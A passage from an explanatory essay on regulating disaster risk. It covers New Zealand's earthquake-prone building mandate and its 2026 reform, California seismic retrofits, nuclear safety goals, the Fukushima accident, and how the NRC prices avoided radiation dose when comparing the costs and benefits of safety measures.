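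One proposal is to design for "functional recovery", meaning that the building can support its basic intended use again, after repairs if necessary. Such a standard would need a time limit, because almost any damaged building can be restored eventually. Immediate occupancy is a different goal, which requires the building to be safe to enter straight after the earthquake, though some of its equipment may not work.

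Federal policy has moved in this direction. The 2018 law that renewed the national earthquake program calls for resilience across whole communities, and a paper listed by WBDG, a building-design resource, describes codes as one way to achieve it. The 2020 NEHRP Provisions, from the federal emergency agency (FEMA 2020), added a reliability target for keeping hospitals and other essential facilities working. For ordinary buildings, they aim to reduce repair costs only "where practicable". In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote that functional recovery was still being developed, with many gaps in the evidence on its costs and benefits.

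Japan designs buildings to stay usable after an earthquake, through both government mandates and engineering culture, according to The Press Democrat's *Buildings can be designed to withstand earthquakes*. The United States leaves the choice to owners, and Architect reports that few of them want to exceed the code. But owners pay the whole construction bill, while much of the benefit of a quick recovery goes to tenants, customers and neighboring businesses. Low demand from owners is therefore weak evidence that the extra strength isn't worth the cost to the city as a whole.

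## Retrofit mandates for old buildings and their cost per life saved

A stricter code for new buildings does not strengthen old ones, which cause most earthquake deaths. Some governments therefore order owners to strengthen or demolish the weakest buildings. New Zealand adopted such a mandate nationwide after the Christchurch earthquake of 22 February 2011, which killed 185 people. The collapse of one concrete office building killed 115 of them. About 40 others died when brick buildings failed, and most of these victims were outside, where walls and parapets fell on them.

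### How New Zealand's mandate works

New Zealand's retrofit mandate dates from a 2016 amendment to the Building Act. Beca's *Economic Analysis of New Zealand's Earthquake-Prone Buildings* (2025), which the engineering firm prepared for the government, describes how it works. Local councils look for buildings in three categories: unreinforced masonry (brick or stone without steel inside), buildings from before 1976 that have at least three stories or are at least 12 meters tall, and, outside the low-risk zones, smaller buildings from before 1935. The owner of a suspect building must get an engineer to rate it.

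The rating compares the building's strength with the minimum for a similar new building on the same site. A building that scores below 34 percent is "earthquake-prone". It goes on a public register, and the owner has to display a notice on it and pay to either strengthen it to at least 34 percent or pull it down. The 2016 law allowed 15 years for this in high-risk areas, 25 in medium-risk areas and 35 in low-risk areas. Some hospitals, schools, emergency buildings and buildings on busy streets get half as long.

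The mandate sets a much lower standard for old buildings than the code sets for new ones. The hazard curve in the previous section assumes that doubling the shaking cuts its probability to a quarter. On that curve, a building with 34 percent of the required strength would experience shaking beyond its capacity almost nine times as often as a new one.

### What Beca modeled

Beca studied 2,570 listed buildings in Auckland, Wellington, Christchurch, Dunedin, Whanganui and Feilding. It sorted them into ten types: three of unreinforced masonry, five of concrete, one of steel with heavy cladding, and one of light timber with some brickwork. For each type, its engineers sketched a retrofit of one example building, priced it, and scaled the price to the rest. In Wellington, reaching 34 percent of the new building standard costs between NZ$700 and NZ$3,000 per square meter, depending on the type.

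The engineers then used fragility curves to estimate how many buildings of each type would be damaged or collapse, with and without the retrofit, at five levels of shaking from the 100-year to the 2,500-year level. They estimated deaths from the number of people inside, assuming that a complete collapse kills 20 percent of the occupants of a brick building, 15 to 20 percent in a concrete one, and 0.5 percent in a light timber one. The model also includes people on the pavement, injuries, repairs, and the cost of disruption while buildings are unusable.

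New Zealand's official VSL is NZ$17.5 million. Beca counted a critical injury as 0.4 of a death and a serious one as 0.1. Dividing the avoided casualty losses by the VSL gives the number of "equivalent deaths" prevented. The benefit-cost ratios in the table weight each level of shaking by its probability and discount the benefits at 2 percent a year over 75 years.

| | Buildings | Cost of reaching 34% | Equivalent deaths prevented in 500-year shaking at night | Benefit-cost ratio |
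|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 1,351 | NZ$4.5 billion | 460 | 0.48 |
| Wellington | 540 | NZ$1.7 billion | 580 | 5.85 |
| Christchurch | 415 | NZ$1.1 billion | 470 | 4.70 |
| Dunedin | 160 | NZ$394 million | 450 | 4.40 |
| Feilding | 77 | NZ$88 million | 60 | 6.31 |
| Whanganui | 27 | NZ$46 million | 160 | 7.87 |

Strengthening a building to 67 percent costs about twice as much as strengthening it to 34 percent, and the extra spending brings much smaller returns. In Whanganui, the first dollar spent on strengthening returns almost eight dollars, but a dollar spent on getting from 34 to 67 percent returns only a little over one.

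Beca put more weight on a different ratio, which assumes that the shaking happens in the same year as the retrofit and ignores how unlikely that is. By this measure the retrofits look good even in Auckland, where they return 24 times their cost in shaking expected once every 2,500 years. But Auckland has only a 3 percent chance of such shaking in 75 years, so the expected return from protecting against it is about 0.7 times the cost. The ratio is useful for seeing how bad a rare earthquake would be, but not for deciding whether to pay for protection against it.

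The disruption losses are hard to believe. In 500-year shaking, the 415 Christchurch buildings would cause NZ$52 billion of disruption, or NZ$126 million per building. Beca's estimate for the entire 2011 earthquake, with all its damage, is also NZ$52 billion. Disruption makes up 72 percent of the benefits in Christchurch and Auckland and 59 percent in Wellington, so the benefit-cost ratios there could be far too high. Without disruption, Christchurch's ratio would fall from 4.7 to about 1.3. Whanganui's would fall only from 7.9 to 6.7, because most of the benefit there comes from avoided deaths and injuries.

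In August 2025 the firm extended the work to all 5,212 buildings then on the register. Beca's *CBA Results for Revised Seismic Risk Mitigation Approach* (2025) acknowledges that some assumptions about disruption probably overstate the losses, although Beca kept them so that the results would stay comparable. But it assumed fewer people in most buildings and refined how it added up the levels of shaking. With these changes, the ratios dropped to 4.2 for Hawke's Bay, 3.2 for the Wellington region, 2.0 for Canterbury (which includes Christchurch), 1.4 for Otago (which includes Dunedin) and 0.3 for Auckland. Beca had little time to check the inventory and the results, and it advised readers to trust the comparisons between options more than the absolute numbers.

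### From benefit-cost ratios to a cost per life

The cost per life saved follows from the figures for the six centers. If a retrofit costs C and has a benefit-cost ratio B, its benefits are worth B × C. If a share s of these benefits comes from avoided deaths and injuries, that part is worth s × B × C, and dividing it by the VSL gives the number of lives saved. The cost C then cancels out:

cost per life saved = VSL ÷ (s × B)

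For Auckland, where s is 19 percent, this gives 17.5 ÷ (0.19 × 0.48), or NZ$192 million. The table's last column subtracts avoided repair costs from the retrofit cost but leaves out the doubtful disruption losses.

| | Share of benefits from avoided casualties | Cost per equivalent life | After deducting avoided repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 19% | NZ$192 million | NZ$184 million |
| Christchurch | 20% | NZ$19 million | NZ$13 million |
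| Wellington | 25% | NZ$12 million | NZ$4 million |
| Feilding | 24% | NZ$12 million | NZ$4 million |
| Dunedin | 51% | NZ$8 million | NZ$6 million |
| Whanganui | 81% | NZ$3 million | NZ$2 million |

These figures are rough because the shares come from 500-year shaking at night, while the ratios cover every level of shaking and average over day and night. The lower ratios from August would perhaps double the cost per life in several places.

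Auckland's figure can be checked against Beca's loss tables. Strengthening avoids casualty losses of NZ$8.0 billion in 500-year shaking, NZ$18.2 billion in 1,000-year shaking and NZ$34.3 billion in 2,500-year shaking. Taking the average loss between each pair of levels, and assuming no further increase beyond the last, the expected saving is

0.001 × 13.1 + 0.0006 × 26.25 + 0.0004 × 34.3 = NZ$0.043 billion a year

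or 2.4 equivalent lives a year. Over 75 years at 2 percent this comes to 94 lives, for a retrofit bill of NZ$4.5 billion, which is NZ$48 million each. Counting weaker shaking would lower the figure a little. So two routes through the same study give answers that differ by a factor of four. Either way, strengthening Auckland's buildings costs well above the VSL per life saved, between about three and eleven times as much.

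Outside Auckland, the case for the mandate depends heavily on New Zealand's increase in the value of a statistical life (VSL) from NZ$4.3 million to NZ$17.5 million between 2021 and 2023. At the old value, only Whanganui's retrofits would have cost less per life saved than the VSL, before deducting avoided repair costs. Parliament passed the 2016 law even though a 2012 study for the government had found very low benefit-cost ratios for strengthening.

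Beca also considered doubling the VSL for events that kill many people at once, to account for aversion to catastrophes, but kept the ordinary value after discussion with the wider project team. Doubling it would have raised Auckland's benefit-cost ratio only from 0.48 to about 0.57, because avoided casualties make up just 19 percent of the benefits there.

### Rare shaking and empty buildings

Retrofitting is such poor value in Auckland because strong shaking is so rare there. Shaking that is expected once in 500 years in Wellington is expected about once in 2,500 years in Christchurch, about once in 5,000 in Dunedin, and once in 10,000 or more in Auckland, but retrofits have to be paid for now in all four cities.

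The number of people inside matters just as much. Suppose it costs NZ$500,000 to strengthen a brick shop that has two people in it on average, counting nights and weekends, and that a collapse would kill 20 percent of them, or 0.4 people. If the work prevents a collapse expected once in 500 years, it saves 0.0008 lives a year, or 0.031 over 75 years at a 2 percent discount rate, which comes to NZ$16 million per life. If the collapse was expected only once in 10,000 years, the same work costs NZ$323 million per life. With 20 people in the shop instead of two, these figures fall to NZ$1.6 million and NZ$32 million.

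A cheaper retrofit can also lower the cost per life saved. Brick façades and parapets tend to fall outward, onto the street, and an owner can tie them back to the building without touching most of the structure. Beca estimates that this costs 70 to 85 percent less than strengthening a one- or two-story brick building to 34 percent. For the shop in the example, an 80 percent saving would lower the cost per life from NZ$16 million to about NZ$3 million, if securing the façade saves as many lives as strengthening the building.

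Securing only the façade probably saves fewer lives than fully strengthening the building, because people inside can still die if the side walls or floors give way. Beca modeled the two as equally protective, but warned that this may be inaccurate and wanted more discussion with technical experts before anyone finalized the numbers. Concrete buildings have no similarly cheap option, because a retrofit limited to the most dangerous weaknesses still costs about 80 percent as much as reaching 34 percent.

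### The reform of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the government announced it would narrow the mandate. Parliament passed the change unanimously on 18 September 2026, with an expected saving of NZ$8.2 billion (US$4.7 billion), according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026). News Wire's *Thousands of New Zealand buildings no longer need earthquake strengthening* (2026) puts the number of buildings leaving the register at about 2,900, or 55 percent.

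New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026) sets out the main changes. Auckland, the Chatham Islands and the low-risk part of the upper North Island leave the system the day after the law receives royal assent. From 1 July 2027, the mandate elsewhere will cover only unreinforced masonry and vulnerable multi-story concrete buildings, and many of these will need less work than before. Councils can still list other buildings that pose a serious risk. Parts of coastal Otago move from the low-risk zone to the medium one, which fits Beca's finding that Dunedin is more dangerous than engineers had thought.

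Beca's August study includes an option that closely resembles the reform. It would cut the retrofit bill from NZ$10.9 billion to NZ$2.3 billion. Under the old law, owners would have had to strengthen or demolish 5,212 buildings. This option would take 2,870 of them off the register. Another 1,627 would stay on it, but their owners would only have to display a notice. These are mostly brick buildings of one or two stories away from priority locations, along with nearly everything in small towns. Owners would have to retrofit the remaining 715, securing the façades of 439 and doing more extensive work on 276.

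In shaking of a strength expected about once in 500 years, Beca's model gives 61 percent more deaths under this option than if owners had completed all the work the old law required, and 104 percent more with no strengthening at all. The option would therefore save about 40 percent as many lives as the full work, for about 20 percent of the cost.

The table uses the same figures to show what each part of the old mandate would have achieved, starting with no strengthening and adding the work in stages. The death counts assume 500-year shaking.

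| | Added cost | Share of deaths prevented | Cost for each 1% of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option resembling the reform | NZ$2.26 billion | 21% | NZ$107 million |
| Retrofitting 740 more buildings, mostly small brick ones | NZ$0.29 billion | 10% | NZ$28 million |
| Bringing every building to 34%, as the old law required | NZ$8.35 billion | 20% | NZ$426 million |

The last row supports the government, because most of the old program's money would have gone to work that costs four times as much per death prevented as the work that remains. Simon Watts, the minister for building and construction, argued that costs out of proportion to the risk were causing buildings to become derelict, and that smaller towns had found the requirements especially hard to meet. The old law would also have saved fewer people than modeled if owners had abandoned their buildings or kept missing deadlines.

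The middle row is the best argument against the reform. Retrofitting another 740 buildings, mainly by securing the façades of small brick ones, would add only 13 percent to the cost of the reduced program and prevent 50 percent more deaths. This work has the lowest cost per death prevented of any part of the program, yet the reform seems to leave it out. The result depends on Beca's generous assumption about secured façades, but even if the extra work saved only half as many lives as estimated, it would still cost about half as much per death prevented as the rest of the reduced program. In Otago, including these buildings raises the benefit-cost ratio from 0.9 to 1.9.

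A critic can also object that the reform is unfair, regardless of its cost-effectiveness. Workers in similar old brick buildings in a small town and in Wellington may face the same danger, but the reform might make only the Wellington building safer, since a notice on the door does not strengthen the walls. The Dutch limit on individual risk exists to prevent this kind of inequality. New Zealand's reform has no equivalent because its requirements depend partly on how many people a building exposes.

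Excluding Auckland is easier to defend. Its 1,351 buildings would account for a large part of the old program's cost, and the benefit-cost ratio stays below one even with estimates of disruption losses that are probably too high. But a rare earthquake there could be very destructive. In shaking expected about once every 2,500 years, modeled deaths in Auckland's listed buildings are 3.5 times as high without the retrofits as with them.

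### Brick buildings, soft stories and hospitals in California

California has no single mandate like New Zealand's. A 1986 state law required cities in the most dangerous earthquake zone to list their unreinforced brick buildings and adopt a program to reduce the risk, but let each city decide whether to make owners strengthen the buildings. Los Angeles had begun requiring this in 1981.

More recent city mandates concern "soft-story" buildings, typically wooden apartment blocks with parking or shops on the ground floor. The openings leave too few walls to resist sideways shaking, so the ground floor can collapse. One such collapse killed 16 people in the 1994 Northridge earthquake. San Francisco began requiring retrofits in 2013 and Los Angeles in 2015. The cost per life saved is lower for these buildings because owners usually need to strengthen only the ground floor, and dozens of people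 may be asleep upstairs. Strong shaking is also much more common in these cities than in Auckland. Both cities let landlords pass some or all of the cost on to tenants through higher rents.

California's hospital law is far more demanding. After the Northridge earthquake, the state required hospitals to replace or strengthen buildings at risk of collapse, and gave them until 2030 to be able to keep treating patients after a strong earthquake. That means protecting water, power and medical equipment as well as the building's frame. Counting only the patients and staff saved from a collapse would give a very high cost per life and leave out people injured elsewhere in the city who need a working hospital that day.

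## Design-basis events and numerical safety goals for nuclear plants

A nuclear plant needs water and power after an earthquake to keep its fuel from melting. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6 percent of the heat the reactor makes at full power and a day later about half a percent. In a large reactor, half a percent is about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage.

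### The events a reactor must survive

Designers start with the design basis, a list of everything the plant must withstand without a serious release of radioactivity. The list covers internal faults, such as a burst pipe or a stuck valve, and external hazards, such as earthquakes and floods. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), includes internal faults with an annual probability above about 1 in 100,000, unless their consequences would be minor. For natural hazards, it lets designers choose a severity that has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year.

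Britain's existing rule uses the looser end of that range. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2020), an engineering firm, describes it as a 1 in 10,000 exceedance frequency, "conservatively evaluated", so designers must estimate the severity of such an event on the high side. The association of western European nuclear regulators treats 1 in 10,000 as a common minimum. The Dutch chose the same exceedance probability for their sea dikes in 1958.

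The designers then have to show that the plant can cope with each event even if the single piece of safety equipment whose failure would do the most harm fails, other equipment is already out of service for maintenance, and ordinary equipment doesn't help. If one pump can cool the reactor, the plant may therefore need three, because one could fail while another is under repair.

ONR allows a higher radiation dose to a neighbor for rarer faults. The upper figure is 1 millisievert (less than most people receive from natural sources in a year) for faults more likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, 10 millisieverts for faults between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 100 millisieverts for faults between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A dose ten times higher has to be ten times rarer, so the scale is risk neutral with respect to dose.

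Analysts also follow each fault through further equipment failures, typically until the whole sequence is less likely than 1 in 10 million a year. Below that frequency, they stop applying the design-basis rules to the sequence. This cutoff is not a limit on the plant's total risk.

### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means having several independent barriers, so that no single failure causes a disaster. ONR describes five levels. The first is careful design and construction to prevent faults, and the second is controls and alarms to catch small deviations early. The third is safety systems that deal with the faults in the design basis. If those systems fail, at the fourth level operators use other equipment and procedures to limit the damage and protect the containment, the strong shell around the reactor. The fifth is emergency response, including evacuation.

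An earthquake may be stronger than the one the plant was designed for, so the analysis must also cover events beyond the design basis. If a reactor's core melted whenever a flood exceeded the 10,000-year level, floods alone would give the reactor a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the American target for all causes combined. Designers must therefore look for "cliff edges", where slightly more water or shaking would make things much worse.

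ONR gives two other reasons to analyze severe accidents separately: the earlier analysis may be wrong or incomplete, and safety equipment may fail in a way nobody predicted. In its draft, ONR tells analysts not to dismiss a severe accident just because it seems improbable. Analysts usually use realistic estimates at this stage, because combining pessimistic assumptions could hide which measures would help. The analysis is manageable because many starting events lead to the same few conditions, such as molten fuel or a build-up of explosive hydrogen.

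### Following an accident through an event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often these barriers would all fail. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with an initiating event and branches each time a safety system could work or fail.

A hypothetical reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 25 years on average, a frequency of 0.04 a year. It has two emergency diesel generators, and the chance that both fail is 0.005. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the fuel, with a 0.05 chance of failure. The pump's controls run on batteries, and there is a 0.1 chance that the crew can't restore power before the batteries run down.

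| After the grid connection fails | Calculation | Annual frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diesel works | 0.04 × 0.995 | 0.0398 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.000171 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.000019 | Core damage |
| Diesels and pump fail | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.05 | 0.000010 | Core damage |

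If the containment fails in one core melt out of ten, the path in the bottom row leads to a release with a frequency of

0.04 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million a year. The two core-damage rows add up to 0.000029, or about 1 in 34,000. A real assessment does this for every initiating event, and the sum over all of them is the plant's core damage frequency.

The weak point is multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. If each diesel had a 5 percent chance of failing independently, both would fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The other half of the 0.005 is for common causes, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both machines. A third diesel would cut the independent part to 0.000125 but leave the common part unchanged, so the total would fall only to about 0.0026, and more copies of the same machine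 would add very little safety beyond that.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. It also drew attention to small leaks and human error, when designers were concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces the accident's effect on risk assessment up to the NRC's 1990s policy statement on using it.

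### The American goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts urged the agency to say how safe a reactor should be. The committee's 1980 trial proposal included a mild form of catastrophe aversion, which raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would have counted as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC's own numerical goals did not include this adjustment.

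The final 1986 policy sets two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Kadak (2008), in MIT lecture notes, gives a cancer death rate of 200 per 100,000 people a year, which makes the cancer goal 2 in a million a year. Accidents killed roughly 50 per 100,000 people a year, so the goal for early deaths is about 1 in 2 million a year.

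Both goals concern risk to individuals, so a plant outside a large city and a plant in a desert could meet them by the same margin. The policy also states that the risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity, but it gives no numerical goal for this.

An inspector can't observe a one-in-a-million cancer risk, so the NRC uses targets closer to the machinery. In 1990 it called a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year a very useful benchmark. Even if the containment failed every time, a plant at that level would meet the cancer goal as long as a release gave the average person within ten miles no more than a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer:

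0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002

The risk of early deaths depends on large releases that happen before people nearby can leave. NRC (1998) refers to a guideline for the frequency of such releases, which its staff had derived from the health goals. The usual figure is 1 in 100,000 a year. At that frequency, a plant meets the goal for early deaths if a large early release would kill no more than 5 percent of the people within a mile. Core damage once in 10,000 years, with the containment failing one time in ten, gives the same release frequency.

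The 1986 policy also suggested that any large release should be rarer than 1 in a million a year, which the NRC acknowledged was stricter than its own health goals required. Its staff then had great trouble defining "large". The figure has survived mainly as a goal for new designs. To meet it, a new reactor whose containment works nine times out of ten must keep core damage rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that same core damage figure for future plants. Designers now predict much lower frequencies, such as about 1 in 2 million a year for the American AP1000.

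None of these numbers is a legal limit. The NRC commissioners told their staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A plant that complies with the detailed regulations is presumed safe enough.

### The British limits

British regulators start from the risk to one person. Under the framework that ONR took over from HSE, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. Between the boundaries, the risk must be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The American cancer goal of 1 in 500,000 is twice the risk that Britain treats as broadly acceptable for the public and one-fiftieth of the risk it treats as intolerable.

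ONR has a separate measure for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, including through cancer. Its upper boundary is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower boundary is 1 in 10 million. The upper boundary matches the American limit for a dam whose failure would kill 100 people. But the upper boundary is the same whether the accident would kill 100 people or 10,000, so it is little evidence that ONR is especially averse to the largest disasters.

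The boundaries guide inspectors and have no legal force of their own. An old plant above the upper boundary can keep running if the operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, though inspectors will want a plan to reduce the risk. ONR (2026) proposes to stop calling the lower figures "objectives", because inspectors shouldn't press for more safety once a plant has reached them. ONR intends to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk figures after a government panel reports. Ministers announced the panel in a statement published by UK Parliament in March 2026, and it will review how regulators interpret the tolerability framework.

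### The accident record

The world's power reactors have run for about 21,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough test of the core damage target, though the result depends on what counts as an accident.

| What counts | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each | 3 | 7,000 reactor-years |
| Reactors whose cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 4,200 reactor-years |
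| The same five, plus five smaller cases of melted or badly damaged fuel | 10 | 2,100 reactor-years |

The smaller cases are Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia in 1977, and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Most of these were early or experimental designs, so it is reasonable to leave them out when judging a modern plant. Some people would drop Chernobyl too, since no Western regulator would have licensed that design. Fukushima had three damaged cores, but one tsunami caused all three, so statistics that assume independent events should not count them separately.

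The record of three accidents is compatible with the American target. If every reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, we would expect about two accidents, and there would be about a 35 percent chance of three or more. At the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more is 9 percent. At 1 in 100,000 it is about 0.1 percent, so the world's reactors have almost certainly not been that safe on average. The record can't test a prediction of 1 in 2 million for a new design, because that would take millions of reactor-years.

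The record for releases is worse. The target is for the containment to fail in fewer than one in ten core melts. Of the five reactors in the table's second row, only the one at Three Mile Island had a containment that worked. Chernobyl had no full containment, and the containments of all three Fukushima reactors leaked.

### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded ground 10 meters above sea level. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had assumed a maximum tsunami height of about 6 meters. The water disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency generators, along with switchboards, cooling-water pumps and some of the batteries.

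Part of the failure was a bad estimate of the hazard. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used a government assessment of where large earthquakes might occur to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. The company considered the scenario hypothetical and asked for further study. The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicenter, stood almost 15 meters above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

The rest was common-cause failure. In the event tree above, the grid, the diesels and the pump fail separately, so their small probabilities multiply to a very small one. If a flood reaches all the electrical equipment, they fail together, and the probability of core damage is about the probability of the flood. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years, the core damage frequency is about 1 in 1,000 a year, 34 times the total from the tree, and more diesels in the same basement would not lower it.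 Risk assessments also usually considered one reactor at a time, while the crews at Fukushima faced three melting cores at once. ONR's draft tells operators to analyze events that affect several facilities on a site, and American plants now keep portable pumps and generators in protected storage.

The accident also exposed a gap in the safety goals. Radiation killed nobody in the first weeks, so Fukushima would hardly count against the American goal for early deaths, although it forced more than 150,000 people from their homes. The NRC's advisers had discussed the loss of land and water supplies in 1980 but proposed no limit. Japan's new regulator has since adopted a working contamination target that an accident releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, around a hundredth of what escaped in 2011, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

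## What nuclear safety rules spend per life saved

After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide which new defenses to order and which would cost too much for the risk they removed. Safety measures at nuclear plants often spare many people a small dose of radiation, so the NRC needs to assign a dollar value to each unit of dose avoided before it can compare costs with benefits.

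### The price of a person-rem

American regulators measure dose in rems. One rem is 10 millisieverts, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. Adding up everyone's dose gives a total in person-rem, so 1,000 people who receive 0.01 rem each receive 10 person-rem together. To price a person-rem, the NRC multiplies the VSL by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. In 1995 this gave

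$3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190

which the agency rounded to $2,000. In a revision published in 2022, the NRC averaged the VSLs of two other federal agencies and took a newer risk figure from the Environmental Protection Agency:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220

or $5,200 after rounding, in 2014 dollars. The older risk figure also covered nonfatal cancers and inherited disease. The staff now plan to value nonfatal cancers separately, and analysts already count damage to property separately.

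The practice goes back to a 1974 hearing on routine releases from reactors. Published estimates at the time ran from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and the commissioners saw no consensus among them. They adopted $1,000 in 1975 as an interim measure. That was worth about $4,400 in 2014 dollars, so much of the 2022 increase only made up for inflation.

Critics had wanted an increase for years. In *The NRC and the Value of Life*, Lyman (2011) objected for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that the NRC valued a life at $3 million while other agencies used $5 million to $9 million. A low value lets plant owners leave out safety systems that a higher one would justify. When the NRC proposed $5,100 in 2015, the group thought that was probably still too low. The draft used an international risk figure that was supposed to include nonfatal cancers, yet it was slightly lower than the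 American estimate for fatal cancers alone. The NRC switched to the American figure, which raised the price by $100. If it had counted every cancer as a death, the price would have been about $10,400.

The industry raised opposing objections, although its comments, as the NRC reproduces them, didn't call the price too high. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, and the plant operator Exelon mainly objected to how the agency would use the price. They opposed frequent updates, thought two significant figures gave a false impression of precision, and warned against adding up tiny doses over large populations. If 10 million people receive a thousandth of a rem each, the total is 10,000 person-rem, which the formula converts into six deaths and a loss of $52 million, even though no individual dose would worry a doctor. The NRC replied that it compares small changes in risk with the cost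 of an action and doesn't calculate a death toll for the population.

### When cost doesn't count

The price has limited influence because the NRC often can't take cost into account. Its backfit rule governs changes it imposes on plants that are already licensed. If the agency decides that a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the owner must adopt it regardless of cost. In 1987, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it would have let the agency consider cost in these decisions. The rule also exempts measures that bring a plant back into compliance with its license or existing regulations.

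Any other backfit must increase safety substantially, and the increase must justify the cost. To judge whether it does, the NRC multiplies the dose avoided by the price per person-rem, adds other benefits such as avoided property damage, and compares the total with the cost. The result isn't binding. When costs and benefits are within about a factor of five of each other, the agency typically relies more on other considerations.

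Neither Congress nor the NRC has set a numerical threshold for "adequate protection". The commissioners decide case by case whether a measure is necessary to provide it, and if they decide it is, there is no limit on what the measure may cost.

### What the NRC ordered after Fukushima

The NRC issued three orders in March 2012. One required every plant to have portable pumps, generators and other equipment to cool the fuel if the plant lost its normal power and water supplies. Another required reliable vents at 31 boiling-water reactors with relatively small containments, similar to those at Fukushima. The commissioners considered both measures necessary for adequate protection, so neither had to pass a cost-benefit test. The third order required better water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel, and the commissioners exempted it from the backfit rule.

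The Nuclear Energy Institute has put the industry's spending on post-Fukushima improvements at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million per reactor. Whether that was a good price depends on how likely an accident was, and the post-Fukushima orders applied to both low-risk and high-risk sites. Suppose a reactor has 25 years left to run and a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, removing all of that risk prevents 0.00035 core melts, so the $40 million works out to about $115 billion per core melt prevented. At a site where a flood would melt the core once in 1,000 years, the figure is only $2.3 billion.

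Some later proposals did have to pass the test. In 2013 the NRC staff studied whether to make owners move used fuel out of crowded pools and into dry casks sooner. They valued avoided radiation dose at both $2,000 and $4,000 per person-rem, and the commissioners dropped the idea the next year. In 2019 a majority of the commissioners removed from the final post-Fukushima rule a requirement that owners protect their emergency equipment against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes, because they thought it didn't meet the backfit rule. Owners had already spent billions on that equipment under a different standard.

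### The argument over filtered vents

The hardest case concerned the containment vents. When a core melts, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment, and operators may have to release them before the pressure breaks it open. The released gas carries radioactive cesium. A filter on the vent line would trap most of it, and several European countries had installed such filters after Chernobyl.

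In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended requiring filtered vents at the 31 reactors, at a cost of about $15 million each. By the staff's own estimate, the benefits they could express in dollars were less than the cost. They argued that this estimate left out too much, including the value of an independent barrier when nobody knows exactly how an accident will unfold. The industry preferred to keep the cesium inside by flooding the containment with water.

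The reactor in the last example has 0.00035 expected core melts, so a $15 million filter must prevent about $43 billion of harm per melt to justify its cost. If it prevented only cancer deaths, it would have to prevent about 4,800 per melt at a VSL of $9 million, or about 14,000 at the old VSL of $3 million.

Counting avoided property damage lowers the net cost of a filter. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, including ¥8 trillion to dismantle the plant. The rest, mostly for compensation and cleanup, was nearly $120 billion, or about $39 billion for each melted core. A filter that prevented all of that would nearly pay for itself, even without counting lives saved. If it prevented half, plus 1,000 deaths, it would cost about $24 million per life saved. But a filter doesn't stop cesium that escapes through leaks, as much of it did in Japan. The decision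 therefore depended far more on how containments fail and what contaminated land is worth than on the price of a person-rem.

In 2013 the commissioners decided not to order filters immediately. They required vents that would still work after a core had melted, and told the staff to keep studying filters. They ended that study in 2015, after the staff calculated that the risk of fatal cancer near these plants was already far below the agency's safety goal. That goal does not include the cost of having to abandon a town.

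### Ceilings and actual spending

A price per person-rem is the most that the NRC would normally make an owner spend to avoid one person-rem of dose, and many measures cost much less. Dividing that price by 0.00058, the current estimate of cancer deaths per person-rem, gives the most an owner would normally have to spend to avoid one cancer death.

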